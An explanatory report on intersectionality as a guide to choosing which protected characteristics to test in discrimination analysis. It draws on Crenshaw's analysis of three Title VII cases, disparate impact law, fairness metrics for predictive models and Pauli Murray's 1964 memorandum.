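# Intersectionality as a guide to choosing protected characteristics in discrimination analysis

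## What is a protected axis, and why does someone have to choose?

Discrimination analysis means checking whether a decision, such as whom to hire or lend money to, favours some groups of people over others. Lawyers do it when they sue an employer, and engineers do it when they test software that scores people. Both compare groups, so somebody first has to decide how to sort people into groups, and that decision can determine the result.

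A hypothetical employer has 400 applicants, 100 from each of four groups. It selects 70 of the Black men, 30 of the Black women, 30 of the white men and 70 of the white women. The table gives the selection rates, where a selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| White | 30% | 70% | 50% |
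| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares Black with white applicants finds that 50% of each group were selected, and comparing men with women gives the same result. If the auditor stopped there, they would report no disparity, even though Black women and white men were selected at less than half the rate of Black men and white women.

In this report, an *axis* is a characteristic used to sort people into groups for comparison, such as race or sex. *Single-axis analysis* tests one axis at a time. An *intersectional group* is a group of people who share a position on two or more axes, such as Black women.

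The same cancelling happens with rates other than 70% and 30%. If the employer selects a share p of Black men and of white women, and a share 1 − p of Black women and of white men, the rate for Black applicants as a whole is (p + 1 − p)/2, which is one half for any p. The same is true for white applicants, for men and for women. At p = 1 the employer selects every Black man and no Black women, yet the overall rates by race and by sex are still 50%. Real gaps will rarely cancel exactly, but partial cancelling also does harm, because it can leave a race gap and a sex gap that both look small while one of the four groups fares much worse.

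Sometimes single-axis figures are more informative. If the employer had selected 70 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 30 Black women, the rates by race would be 60% and 40%, and so would the rates by sex. The two gaps add up, and an auditor who knew this could work out all four group rates from the totals. In the first example, the auditor could not work out the 30% from the totals. Intersectionality is the view that systems of disadvantage such as racism and sexism interact, so that their joint effect cannot be inferred from each alone.

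The American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). She argued that American courts, feminist theory and antiracist politics all treated race and sex as separate, and so overlooked Black women.

### What the law protects

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race or sex, on which a law forbids discrimination. A protected axis is an axis that corresponds to a protected characteristic. Many axes are unprotected. For example, under US federal law, a private employer may reject a job applicant for supporting a particular football team.

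The main American statute on discrimination at work is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A federal agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), enforces it and provides the current text in *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*. The statute covers employers with fifteen or more employees and lists five characteristics: race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Age and disability are not listed because separate federal statutes cover them.

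Disparate treatment, one of two ways an employer can violate Title VII, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. For example, a restaurant manager might throw away every application from a woman. The manager cannot defend this by arguing that the business needed it, though the statute has a narrow exception for jobs that really require a particular sex, religion or national origin.

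Disparate impact is harm that a neutral-looking rule does disproportionately to a protected group, and plaintiffs usually show it with statistics. Say a warehouse requires every applicant to lift a 40-kilogram box. The owner may not have been thinking about sex when setting the rule, but far more women than men will fail. Under the EEOC text, the person suing has to identify a particular practice and show that it causes the disparity. The employer then loses unless it shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The person suing can also win by pointing to an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt. So the warehouse may keep its rule for jobs that involve lifting 40-kilogram boxes, but will struggle to defend it for accounting jobs.

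In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows applies the same reasoning to software that scores résumés. Burrows warns that such tools can shut out qualified workers by race, sex, ethnicity or disability because the data behind them does not reflect all workers. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. The legal test is the same as for the box, which is whether the software measures what the job requires.

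In June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact violate the Constitution because they pressure employers into racial discrimination. The department says an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or helps serve a valid business purpose, and that the person suing must always identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results. This is harder on plaintiffs than the wording of Title VII, which lets them win without identifying an alternative if the employer fails to prove business necessity.

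The wording still stands. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a law firm's note for employers, says the opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private and state-law claims survive. But the EEOC has moved to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring tests. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review, and the law firm Ogletree Deakins reported a projected effective date of January 2027. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing their hiring tools for unintended bias.

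In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of a larger group with the same complaint, and the court first has to accept them as fit representatives. For example, two women on a factory line might sue over promotions on behalf of every woman in the plant. How the court defines the group affects who shares in any award and may also limit which statistics the plaintiffs can use. In two of the three cases in Crenshaw's article, the central issue was whether Black women could represent anyone besides other Black women.

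### How a fairness test of a model works

A model here is a program that uses past cases to predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual arrangement. The model takes what the lender knows about a person and produces a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the person will repay. The lender then picks a cut-off and grants the loan to everyone who scores at or above it.

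To test the model for fairness, an auditor chooses groups, chooses a fairness metric, and compares the groups on it. A fairness metric is a number that compares a model's decisions or errors across groups. Write D = 1 if the person gets the loan and D = 0 if not, Y = 1 if the person would repay and Y = 0 if not, and A for the person's group. Three common standards, for any two groups a and b, are:

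- Equal selection rates: P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b). Both groups get loans at the same rate.
- Equal accuracy: P(D = Y | A = a) = P(D = Y | A = b). The lender makes the right call equally often in both groups.
- Equal false positive rates: P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = b). Among people who would default, both groups get loans at the same rate.

A lender can approve men and women at the same rate but judge one group less accurately. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 50 of each would repay, and the lender approves 50 of each. If the 50 approved men are exactly the ones who would repay, the lender is right about all 100 men. If only 30 of the 50 approved women would repay, the lender has approved 20 women who will default and refused 20 who would have repaid, so it is right about only 60 of the 100 women.

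Much of the public argument about fair algorithms has been over metrics. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would be arrested again. As Mitchell and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that among defendants who were not rearrested, the tool wrongly rated Black defendants high risk twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the developer, replied that among defendants rated high risk, about the same proportion of each race were rearrested. Both findings were correct. Mathematicians then proved that when prediction is imperfect and groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, a tool cannot in general make its ratings equally reliable for every group and also equalise the rates of false positives and false negatives.

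Both sides in that dispute compared defendants by race. They fought over the metric and took the axis for granted.

Even when everyone agrees on the groups, they can disagree about the comparison. In October 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to admissions at four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland (Moriah Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). The district had begun to consider the poverty levels of the schools that applicants came from, and the Asian American share of places fell. A group of parents sued, claiming that the district designed the policy to disadvantage Asian American children. Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students were not underrepresented compared with the pool of applicants, even though they had lost ground compared with the years before the change.

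The formulas above don't determine what A should stand for. Each works equally well if A is race, sex, the pair (race, sex) or month of birth. In the opening example, the employer meets the standard of equal selection rates when A is race and when A is sex, but fails it when A is the pair. Mitchell and colleagues list the axis among the choices that come before any notation, and call it "highly context-specific". In employment, credit and housing, discrimination law names the characteristics. Elsewhere, an auditor has to base the choice on the history of oppression in a given place, the task, and the setting in which people will use the model.

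### Three choices that are easy to confuse

"Choosing the groups" covers three separate decisions, and getting one of them right does not take care of the others.

An auditor of a hiring tool might pick race and sex because Title VII lists them, and add age because another statute covers it. For a tool that no discrimination law covers, the auditor has to justify each axis on its merits.

Someone has to decide how finely to divide each axis. Race could be divided into two groups, five, or several dozen, and age could be split at 40 or into decades. Mitchell and colleagues note that much of the technical literature uses just two groups, one advantaged and one disadvantaged, and that which racial groups matter varies by cultural context. A coarse category can hide differences just as a single axis can. The Maryland case treats "Asian American" as one group, though the label includes families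 from China, India, Vietnam and many other places.

An auditor can test race and sex separately, or combine the two axes and test the groups they form together. According to Mitchell and colleagues, most research on fairness in machine learning looks at one attribute at a time.

Adding more axes doesn't make an audit more intersectional if the auditor still tests each axis separately. In the opening example, adding age as a third separate test would leave the rates by race and by sex at 50%, and the auditor would still have no figure for Black women. Dividing race more finely would not supply that figure either, since each finer group would still mix men with women. Combining race and sex reveals the gap, but the auditor must first choose those two axes.

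Combining axes makes each group smaller, which weakens the statistical evidence. Five racial categories, two sexes and three age bands make ten groups if the auditor tests each axis separately, and 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 if the auditor combines all three. Divided among 30 groups, the employer's 400 applicants average about 13 per group. If the employer had seen only ten Black men and ten Black women, and selected seven of the men and three of the women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 18% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples). Crenshaw described the same difficulty for plaintiffs: a Black woman who may use only figures about Black women may have too few Black female colleagues to show a statistically significant pattern, and would often do better with figures that also include white women or Black men.

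Title VII settles the first of these choices for employers but leaves most of the rest open. It has no list of racial categories. It joins its five characteristics with "or" and has no provision on combining them, so judges had to decide whether a Black woman could sue for discrimination against Black women specifically.

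## What did courts decide in the three cases Crenshaw examined?

In 1976 a federal trial judge in St. Louis ruled that Black women could not sue under Title VII as Black women. Crenshaw examined that ruling along with two others, from California and Mississippi, in which judges let Black women sue but would not let them represent anyone else. She called her review cursory, and three cases cannot show how often courts ruled this way. In *Intersectionality and Title VII*, Mayeri places the St. Louis and California rulings in an "anti-canon" that had emerged by the late 1980s, a set of decisions that critics cited as examples of the law going wrong.

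### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

Emma DeGraffenreid and four other Black women had worked at General Motors' assembly plant in St. Louis. The company hired no Black women before 1964, and before 1970 it employed only one, a janitor. Until May 1970 it kept all women off the assembly line, explaining that Missouri limited women to a nine-hour day and that sending them home early could disrupt production. Some women worked in the cushion room, which made seats and upholstery, but none of them were Black.

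In January 1974, during a recession, General Motors cut jobs. Its union agreement required it to lay off the newest workers first, and every Black woman it had hired after 1970 lost her job. The rule did not mention race or sex. The five women argued that it continued the effects of the earlier discrimination, because they would have applied between 1965 and 1967 and built up seniority if the company's practices had not kept them out.

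In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc*, Judge Wangelin (1976) reconsidered the court's earlier refusal to decide the case without a trial, and then ruled for General Motors. In the passages Crenshaw quotes, the judge wrote that the women "should not be allowed to combine statutory remedies to create a new 'super-remedy'". The court would look for race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both".

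The court saw no sex discrimination for the seniority rule to prolong, because General Motors had hired women for years before 1964. The women it had hired were white. The court dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join *Mosley v. General Motors*, a race discrimination suit against the same company. The plaintiffs replied that this would defeat the purpose of their case, since they were not complaining about race alone. The *Mosley* plaintiffs won part of their case in 1980, but that court never considered the seniority system.

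The judge refused a combined claim for two reasons. The first was that nothing in the legislative history of Title VII indicated that Congress meant to create a class of Black women with greater standing than, for example, a Black man. The second was that courts would open "the hackneyed Pandora's box" if they allowed new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

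The arithmetic is correct, since Title VII's five characteristics can combine, two or more at a time, in 26 ways, and each combination contains many groups. But these plaintiffs asked the court to recognise one group, and they had a hiring record to support the request. The court could have heard their claim without agreeing to hear one from every other group that someone might name.

The point about Congress is also open to doubt. According to Mayeri, the lawyer Pauli Murray wrote a memorandum in April 1964, while the Senate was considering the bill, that reached members of Congress. Murray argued that without a ban on sex discrimination, Title VII would offer real equality to only half of the potential Black workforce. The memorandum shows that someone had raised the position of Black women with legislators before they voted, though an advocate's memorandum does not prove what Congress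 intended.

Crenshaw's best evidence against the Pandora's box argument is in a footnote about white men. Suppose an employer reserves training places for women and for Black workers, and a white man who misses out sues. The employer can answer a claim of race discrimination alone by pointing to the white women it accepted, and a claim of sex discrimination alone by pointing to the Black men. On the St. Louis court's reasoning, he should lose both claims, because he is complaining that the employer disfavours people who are both white and male. Yet Crenshaw found no case in which a court had rejected a white man's claim on this ground. She argues that judges treat white men as the norm and so do not notice that "white man" is also a combination of race and sex.

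Failing to find a case is weak evidence that none exists, but the argument doesn't depend on the search. A court that hears the white man's claim has already accepted a class defined by both race and sex, so it needs some other reason to reject such a class for Black women.

The women appealed, and in 1977 the appeals court affirmed the ruling in part and reversed it in part. It upheld the dismissal of the challenge to the layoffs, but for reasons unrelated to combining race and sex. After the parties had submitted the case, the Supreme Court held in *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* that a neutral seniority system is lawful even if it prolongs the effects of discrimination from before Title VII took effect. That holding defeated the complaint about the early years, and any complaint about later hiring had missed the deadline. The appeals court did find that the race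 discrimination claim needed to be reconsidered.

Crenshaw cites only the trial court's opinion. She reports its reasoning accurately, but the women would have lost their challenge to the layoffs even if the judge had recognized Black women as a protected group. Black men with equally short service would have faced the same obstacle.

### Moore v. Hughes Helicopters

Tommie Moore claimed that her employer, Hughes Helicopters, passed over Black women between 1975 and 1979 for supervisory jobs and for skilled craft jobs in the top six of its twenty pay grades. Hughes filled the craft jobs by subjectively judging people's capability and experience. Moore brought a disparate impact case, so she needed statistical evidence.

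Moore wanted to sue on behalf of all the women and all the Black workers in her 1,562-member bargaining unit, but the trial court allowed her to represent only the Black women. The appeals court upheld that decision in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters, Inc., a Div. of Summa Corp* (Choy, 1983). It seriously doubted that Moore would adequately represent white women, because she had complained to the EEOC as a Black woman and never simply as a woman.

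Crenshaw argues that a complaint of discrimination "against females" only looks more inclusive than Moore's. A white woman can make it without mentioning her race, but she may be no better able to represent Black women than Moore was to represent white women. Courts nevertheless treated the white woman's complaint as the standard case of sex discrimination and Moore's as a hybrid.

The judges had reason for caution, because if Moore had represented white women and Black men badly and lost, those groups might have lost the right to sue for themselves. On Black men, there was also evidence that Crenshaw does not discuss. The trial court concluded from Moore's pre-trial testimony that she did not believe Hughes discriminated against Black men in choosing supervisors. It added that Black men made up a larger share of Hughes's workforce than of the Los Angeles County labour force. Judge Choy had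 qualms about this second reason, because a court should not decide whether the claim is true when deciding whom Moore could represent. The objection to the ruling is stronger for white women. The court relied on the wording of Moore's EEOC complaint to exclude them, but in June 1979 the top six grades contained 427 men and 8 women, so white women had much the same grievance as Moore.

The table shows who held the job of first-level supervisor. The percentages appear in Crenshaw's article and the head counts in the court's opinion.

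| | January 1976 | June 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 43 (76.8%) | 64 (70.3%) |
| Black men | 5 (8.9%) | 10 (10.9%) |
| White women | 1 (1.8%) | 3 (3.3%) |
| Black women | 0 (0%) | 2 (2.2%) |
| All supervisors, including other groups | 56 | 91 |

Crenshaw presents these percentages as ranges, but they are the first and last figures in a series. Choy's fuller table has higher shares in between, with Black men at 14.0% in June 1976 and white women at 4.8% in June 1977.

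Moore argued that Black women's share of the better jobs should roughly match their share of the bargaining unit, which averaged 4.9%. By that measure, four or five of the 91 supervisors in June 1979 should have been Black women, but two were. Promoting two more would have raised their share to 4.4%. According to Crenshaw, the court observed that promoting only two Black women would have produced the expected distribution, and it declined to find a disparate impact.

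The court's reluctance is understandable on those numbers. If each appointment were a random draw from a workforce that was 4.9% Black women, two or fewer of the 91 supervisors would be Black women about 17% of the time. But Moore's numbers were small partly because the court had confined her to Black women. With all women in the class, she could have compared 6 female supervisors with 85 male ones. If, hypothetically, women made up a fifth of the unit, she could have argued that about 18 of the supervisors should have been women, and two promotions would have closed very little of that gap.

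In the craft jobs, the main problem with Moore's statistics was the benchmark, rather than small numbers. The top six grades grew from 245 workers in September 1976 to 435 in June 1979, and they included no Black women on any of the four dates in the court's table. By Moore's benchmark, there should have been about 21 by June 1979. The court, however, would count only Black women qualified for the work, and it held that Moore had not shown that there were any, either in her unit or in the wider labour pool. It cited figures for the Los Angeles area in which Black women made up 0.2% of workers in comparable jobs, which would mean fewer than one expected among 435 workers.

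The change of benchmark therefore hurt this part of Moore's case more than the size of her group did. The new benchmark also has a weakness, because if other employers in Los Angeles were keeping Black women out of skilled craft work, comparing Hughes with them would make its record look normal.

A broader class might still have lost, because the trial court had also found that even if Moore's statistics were enough to raise a presumption of discrimination, Hughes had rebutted them.

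### Payne v. Travenol

Travenol Laboratories was the largest employer in Cleveland, Mississippi, where its plant made and packaged drugs, mainly intravenous solutions. In *Payne v. Travenol Laboratories, Inc*, Judge Williams (1982) describes how the company sorted workers by both race and sex. Until 1964, all its workers except custodians were white. It began hiring Black workers for other jobs under pressure from the Navy's affirmative action office, and at the same time started requiring a tenth-grade education. Staff above the assembly line remained almost all white until 1974.

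Workers on the line were either assemblers, who filled, capped and inspected bottles, or material handlers, who kept supplies moving. Neither job required special skills, but material handlers earned considerably more. Until 1968, Travenol had the state employment agency refer only women for assembler jobs and only men for material handler jobs.

In March 1972 two Black women, Willie Mae Payne and Alma Jean Williams, and one Black man, James Williams, sued Travenol for race discrimination. The trial court provisionally allowed them to represent a class of all Black employees and applicants. In May 1973 Payne added a claim of sex discrimination, and a week later James Williams withdrew, citing his religious views. Travenol then asked the court to narrow the class, and in December 1974 the court removed Black men from it.

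The court reasoned that the women now had a conflict of interest with the men. If they proved that Travenol had kept women out of the material handler jobs, the men who benefited from that practice would be worse off.

In 1976, the trial court found that Travenol had discriminated by both race and sex. Crenshaw points out that these women did better than Moore because the court let them use statistics showing a pattern of discrimination against Black workers generally. The remedies went only to Black women, although the trial court had found that Black men were victims too. They included priority for applicants whom Travenol had turned away, and constructive seniority, which is credit for the time a person would have worked without the discrimination.

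In 1982 the appeals court upheld the exclusion of Black men from the class. Williams wrote for the majority that a court "should not lightly reject" a Black woman's claim to represent all Black workers and all women. If an employer favoured white men over everyone else, she might well represent both groups. But Payne was claiming that Travenol favoured men, including Black men, in assigning jobs. The usual solution would have been a separate subclass led by a Black man, but by then no Black man was left among the plaintiffs. The women's lawyers had asked the trial court to notify Black men so that one could come forward. The court declined, and the majority held that it had no duty to notify them.

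Goldberg dissented from this part of the ruling in *Payne v. Travenol Laboratories, Inc.* The trial court had heard no testimony that Black men and Black women were in conflict. An order could affect only future openings, so no man would lose a material handler's job he already held. Black men and Black women could still compete for those openings, but so can the members of any class that wins a Title VII case. Courts deal with that competition when they award remedies, after they have decided whether the employer discriminated.

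The majority's caution makes most sense before the trial, when nobody could know whether the women's lawyers would neglect the race claim. By the end of the trial, the lawyers had proved that claim for Black men as well as Black women. The majority replied that an actual conflict at the outset was enough to justify excluding the men. Goldberg's view seems better here, because the exclusion was meant to protect Black men from neglect that never happened, and it denied them their share of the remedy.

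Crenshaw concludes from the case that a Black woman who spells out how sex discrimination affects her may lose the right to represent Black men, and that she can avoid this risk by leaving sex out. The order of events in the Travenol suit supports this. The court accepted a class of all Black workers while the suit was about race and narrowed it after Payne added sex, though the departure of the only male plaintiff also influenced the decision. Because Black women faced this choice, Crenshaw was not surprised that many Black people saw talk of Black women's particular interests as dangerously divisive.

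### The same or different?

Crenshaw admits that her criticisms can look inconsistent. She faults the St. Louis court for ignoring how Black women's experience at work differs from white women's, but faults the other two courts for treating Black women as too different to represent white women or Black men. She seems to have to say either that Black women are the same as others and are harmed when courts treat them differently, or that they are different and are harmed when courts treat them the same.

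Crenshaw answers that the contradiction appears only if discrimination against Black women always takes one form. She compares it to traffic at an intersection, where an accident may involve cars from any one of four directions or from all of them. A Black woman may suffer discrimination much as white women do, or much as Black men do. She may suffer the combined effects of one practice that disadvantages Black people and another that disadvantages women. She may also suffer discrimination specifically as a Black woman, which is not the sum of race and sex discrimination.

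Travenol shut out Black women along with Black men when it refused to hire Black workers at its plant, and it held back Black women along with white women when it reserved the better-paid job on the line for men. At General Motors, the cushion room employed white women but no Black women, so a comparison of women with men would have missed Black women's exclusion. These statements describe different practices, so they don't contradict each other.

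Crenshaw adds that skid marks do not always show which driver caused an accident. She likens a court that demands proof of race discrimination or of sex discrimination to a bystander who won't call an ambulance until someone has identified the driver. In each case, the same employer was responsible whichever characteristic had cost the women their jobs or promotions, and Title VII forbids discrimination on the basis of both race and sex. Although courts, unlike ambulance crews, have to assign blame, the court could have held the employer liable without working out how much of the harm was due to each characteristic.

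The comparison is less useful for deciding who may represent whom. People injured in the same accident can want different things from a lawsuit, so a judge in a case like *Payne* has to consider their interests as well as the cause of their injuries.

Crenshaw acknowledges that some courts had already taken a different approach. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), the appeals court that later decided *Payne* held that Title VII protects Black women against discrimination aimed at them specifically. Crenshaw objects that the judges in such rulings still seemed to regard these claims as unusual and white women's claims as the standard.

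The decisions on representation were mixed, and some supported both sides. Crenshaw cites *Edmondson v. Simon*, from a federal trial court in Illinois, for refusing to hold that no Black woman could ever represent both Black people and women without a conflict. In another footnote, she lists the same decision among those that denied Black women the right to represent Black men. A Texas case on that list, *Vuyanich v. Republic National Bank of Dallas*, also appears in Williams's opinion as support for letting a Black woman represent both groups when the employer favours white men. A judge can consistently reject a blanket ban and still find a conflict in the case at hand.

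## Why were race and sex the relevant axes in Crenshaw's argument?

Crenshaw set out to write Black feminist criticism, which was enough to make race and sex her starting axes. The cases then gave her reasons to keep them. According to Michigan Public's *A legal scholar and 'Backtalker' defends critical race theory* (2026), Crenshaw thought of intersectionality in the late 1980s while studying the General Motors ruling, which the broadcaster wrongly attributes to the Supreme Court. Her article combines a general argument about how courts recognise discrimination with facts about particular employers that made race and sex the traits to examine. Someone studying a different decision could use the general argument but would need the facts of that case.

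### The "but for" test

A court can test for discrimination by asking whether an employer would have treated a worker better if one trait, such as her sex, had been different and everything else had been the same. If a white woman was denied a promotion that a white man with the same record would have received, her sex made the difference.

In Crenshaw's reading, American law assumes that a hiring process would be fair if race or sex did not interfere with it, and courts try only to remove the interference. People disadvantaged in only one way can show this interference most easily. A white woman needs to claim only that she would have done well but for her sex, because her race did her no harm. For the same reason, race discrimination is easiest to show for Black men, or for Black people with money and education. White women's experience therefore becomes the standard picture of sex discrimination,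 and relatively privileged Black people's experience that of race discrimination.

She argues that courts also tend to assume that someone who discriminates by sex treats all women alike. If white women do well at a company and Black women do badly, a judge may conclude that the company does not discriminate against women, as the St. Louis court did. Or the judge may conclude that the two groups have conflicting interests and cannot share a lawsuit. The courts in *Moore* and *Payne* reached versions of this second conclusion. Courts then overlook harms that fit neither the standard picture of race discrimination nor that of sex discrimination.

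Two imaginary employers show where the "but for" test itself fails. One hires only white men, and the other hires everyone except Black women. A Black woman applies to both, and a judge asks what would have happened if she had been white, male, or both.

| | If she were white | If she were male | If she were both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer hires only white men | Rejected | Rejected | Hired |
| Employer rejects only Black women | Hired | Hired | Hired |

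If an employer hires only white men, changing just a Black woman's race or just her sex would not get her hired, so she cannot prove race discrimination or sex discrimination, even though both traits count against her. A white woman rejected by the same employer could prove sex discrimination, and a Black man could prove race discrimination.

At the employer that rejects only Black women, a Black woman passes the test on both race and sex. A judge would miss the discrimination only by asking instead whether the company hires women and whether it hires Black workers. That is close to what happened in St. Louis. Crenshaw discusses both mistakes under the heading of "but for", but they need different corrections. For the first employer, the judge has to change both traits together. For the one that rejects only Black women, it is enough to compare the Black woman with a white woman or a Black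 man, rather than relying on the totals for each sex and race.

Whether judges modelled sex discrimination on white women is a historical question, and Crenshaw offers her conclusion only "to the extent that this general description is accurate". Mayeri's history partly supports that description. Black women brought many of the early suits that established sexual harassment as a form of sex discrimination, so white women's claims were not the only ones that shaped the law. But advocates often paid less attention to race as they recast such claims to cover women in general. By 1980, when the EEOC published harassment guidelines for comment, some advocates worried that policymakers had forgotten where the law came from. Lawyers looking for broad support may therefore have contributed to the pattern that Crenshaw blames on legal doctrine.

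### The basement

To show who gets a remedy under this approach, Crenshaw imagines a basement containing everyone disadvantaged by race, sex, class, sexual preference, age or physical ability. They stand on one another's shoulders, with those who have all of these disadvantages at the bottom and those who have only one at the top, touching the ceiling. Above it is a room for people with no disadvantages, who open a hatch and admit anyone who can say that she would be upstairs too but for the ceiling. In practice, only the top layer can climb through. Everyone else has to wait below unless they can pull themselves into a group that the people upstairs will admit.

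Crenshaw's basement analogy stacks people by how many factors disadvantage them, with those disadvantaged by only one factor just below the ceiling. If an employer hires only white men, the relevant factors are race and sex. White women and Black men are each disadvantaged by one factor, so they are just below the ceiling. Black women are disadvantaged by both, so they are one layer further down.

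*Basements and Intersections* (2013) argues that mainstream feminist theory largely forgot the basement image while the traffic intersection became famous, and so lost sight of Crenshaw's account of how law reproduces hierarchy. The basement image also matters for choosing axes, because in it Crenshaw names four besides race and sex, none of which was the subject of the three lawsuits. Her traffic comparison explains how one injury can have several causes, but doesn't specify which axes the roads represent.

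Taken literally, though, the image can mislead, because it places people lower with each added disadvantage, so a Black woman always stands below a white man. The hypothetical employer that favoured Black men and white women over everyone else doesn't fit that ranking. Crenshaw's wider argument can account for this employer, because she allows for discrimination specific to Black women. An auditor who checked only the people with the most disadvantages would find the employer's discrimination against Black women but miss its discrimination against white men.

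Crenshaw also argues that if reformers started with the most disadvantaged people, those with a single disadvantage would benefit too. This is true if one barrier holds everyone back, but less clear if there are several. For example, General Motors could have hired Black women into its cushion room in the 1960s while still keeping all women off the assembly line.

### What made race and sex the relevant axes

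Title VII limited which characteristics the plaintiffs could base their lawsuits on. It does not mention class, and in 1989 courts did not read its ban on sex discrimination to cover sexual orientation. But it lists five characteristics, so the statute alone does not explain why Crenshaw used two. Congress could also have written a different list. The EEOC notes that earlier executive orders for federal contractors covered race, color and creed, and that earlier civil rights bills would have covered sex, ancestry and union membership.

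Travenol and General Motors had both treated workers differently by race and by sex, so an analyst had to group workers by both to see what the companies had done. Title VII also covers religion, but nobody in the three cases accused an employer of discriminating by religion.

Crenshaw had a historical reason to expect racism and sexism to interact. One of her examples is rape law, which had long treated a woman's chastity as something to protect. Some courts told juries they could presume that a white woman was chaste, but not that a Black woman was. Feminists who described these laws as men's control over women overlooked that Black women got no such protection. Antiracist politics concentrated on the lynching of Black men. The sexist demand for chastity and the racist assumption that Black women were promiscuous together produced a harm that neither would have produced alone.

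The plaintiffs themselves also complained of race and sex discrimination. This is weaker evidence than it seems that race and sex were the relevant axes, because people who sue under a statute describe their injuries in its terms. A woman laid off by General Motors might have believed that being a single mother also contributed to her layoff, but she had little reason to say so in a Title VII complaint.

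Some employers refused to hire unmarried mothers, and Mayeri describes how lawyers challenged them. In 1968 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law group, sued Southwestern Bell over such a rule as race discrimination. It lost, and the judge did not consider whether the rule discriminated by sex. In 1970 a Black woman complained to the EEOC about a similar rule after an employer rejected her for a job as a telephone operator. The agency found race discrimination because 80% of births outside marriage in the surrounding community were to nonwhite women. It also found sex discrimination because, even if the employer asked men about their children, it could not tell who was answering truthfully. Title VII doesn't list marriage or parenthood, but it could still prohibit such a rule as race and sex discrimination.

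People affected by a rule can also guess wrong about which axis matters. Crenshaw recalls visiting an exclusive men's club with two Black men from her law school study group, one of them a member. When the member came out looking embarrassed, she and her other friend prepared for a racial barrier. In fact, both guests could come in, but she had to use the back door because she was a woman.

She also reports an exercise in which female law professors each listed the three main factors that described them. Almost all the white women put their gender first or second, and none mentioned race. All the women of color put race first and gender second. Crenshaw's explanation is that people start with whatever sets them against the dominant norm. If she is right, an analyst who relies on people's self-descriptions will tend to miss the traits that give them an advantage.

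### Murray's memorandum of 1964

Pauli Murray had reasoned similarly while Congress was still deciding which characteristics Title VII would list. The House had added sex to the bill in February 1964, but the Senate could still have removed it. As Mayeri recounts, opponents of the amendment feared that it would clutter the bill and endanger its main purpose, ending discrimination against Black people. The amendment's most vocal supporters said that white women needed it, because employers afraid of race discrimination charges would otherwise prefer Black workers. Neither side asked what would happen to a Black woman if an employer rejected her for being a woman.

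Murray's memorandum judged the bill by whether it would protect Black women. Murray wrote that, compared with white women, they stayed single longer, had more children, spent more years in the labor market, had less education, earned less and carried a heavier burden as heads of families. A race-only law would let employers keep rejecting these women, many of whom had families to support, because of their sex. Murray added that a Black woman would find it "exceedingly difficult" to tell whether she had been denied a job because of her race or her sex. Under a race-only law, she could lose her claim because of that uncertainty.

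Murray argued for adding a second axis to the statute, whereas Crenshaw asked courts to combine the two it already contained. Both began with people whom a race-only analysis would fail and asked what else stood in their way. The same reasoning could have supported adding age or disability, given evidence that these also kept Black workers out of jobs.

The memorandum also compares the histories of the two movements. In a passage reprinted in the American Social History Project's *A Feminist Draws Parallels Between African Americans' and Women's Rights*, Murray writes that women and Black people had "held strikingly similar positions in American society". This comparison treats them as two separate groups and would work just as well if there were no Black women. Crenshaw later objected to the phrase "Blacks and women" because people who use it often seem to have forgotten Black women. Her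 objection applies to Murray's comparison, but not to the part of the memorandum about Black women's working lives.

### A different problem brings in different axes

If the problem determines which axes are relevant, a different problem should make different axes relevant. In *Mapping the Margins*, Crenshaw (1991) turned from employment to violence against women of color, drawing partly on a brief field study of battered women's shelters in minority communities in Los Angeles. Race and gender remained her main axes, but immigration status, language and class also mattered.

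Immigration status mattered because of a federal rule against sham marriages. People who came to the United States to marry a citizen or permanent resident had to stay married for two years before applying for permanent residence, and both spouses had to take part in the application. A violent husband could therefore threaten his wife with deportation. In 1990 Congress created a waiver for battered spouses, who could support their applications with reports from police, doctors, psychologists, schools or social agencies. Many immigrant women had trouble getting this evidence. One family counsellor described wives who lived with several generations of relatives and had no chance to make a private phone call or leave the house.

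Language mattered because of a rule at a New York shelter. A Latina had fled with her teenage son after her husband threatened to kill them both, and a hotline found a shelter that would take mothers with sons. The shelter refused her because she spoke too little English to take part in its support group. It would not let her son translate because it said this would victimise her further. By then she had been wandering the streets and muggers had attacked her twice. The shelter agreed to take her after several more calls, but she never called back.

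Class mattered because women need somewhere to go when they leave violent relationships. One shelter provider told Crenshaw that nearly 85% of her clients went back, largely because they had trouble finding work and housing.

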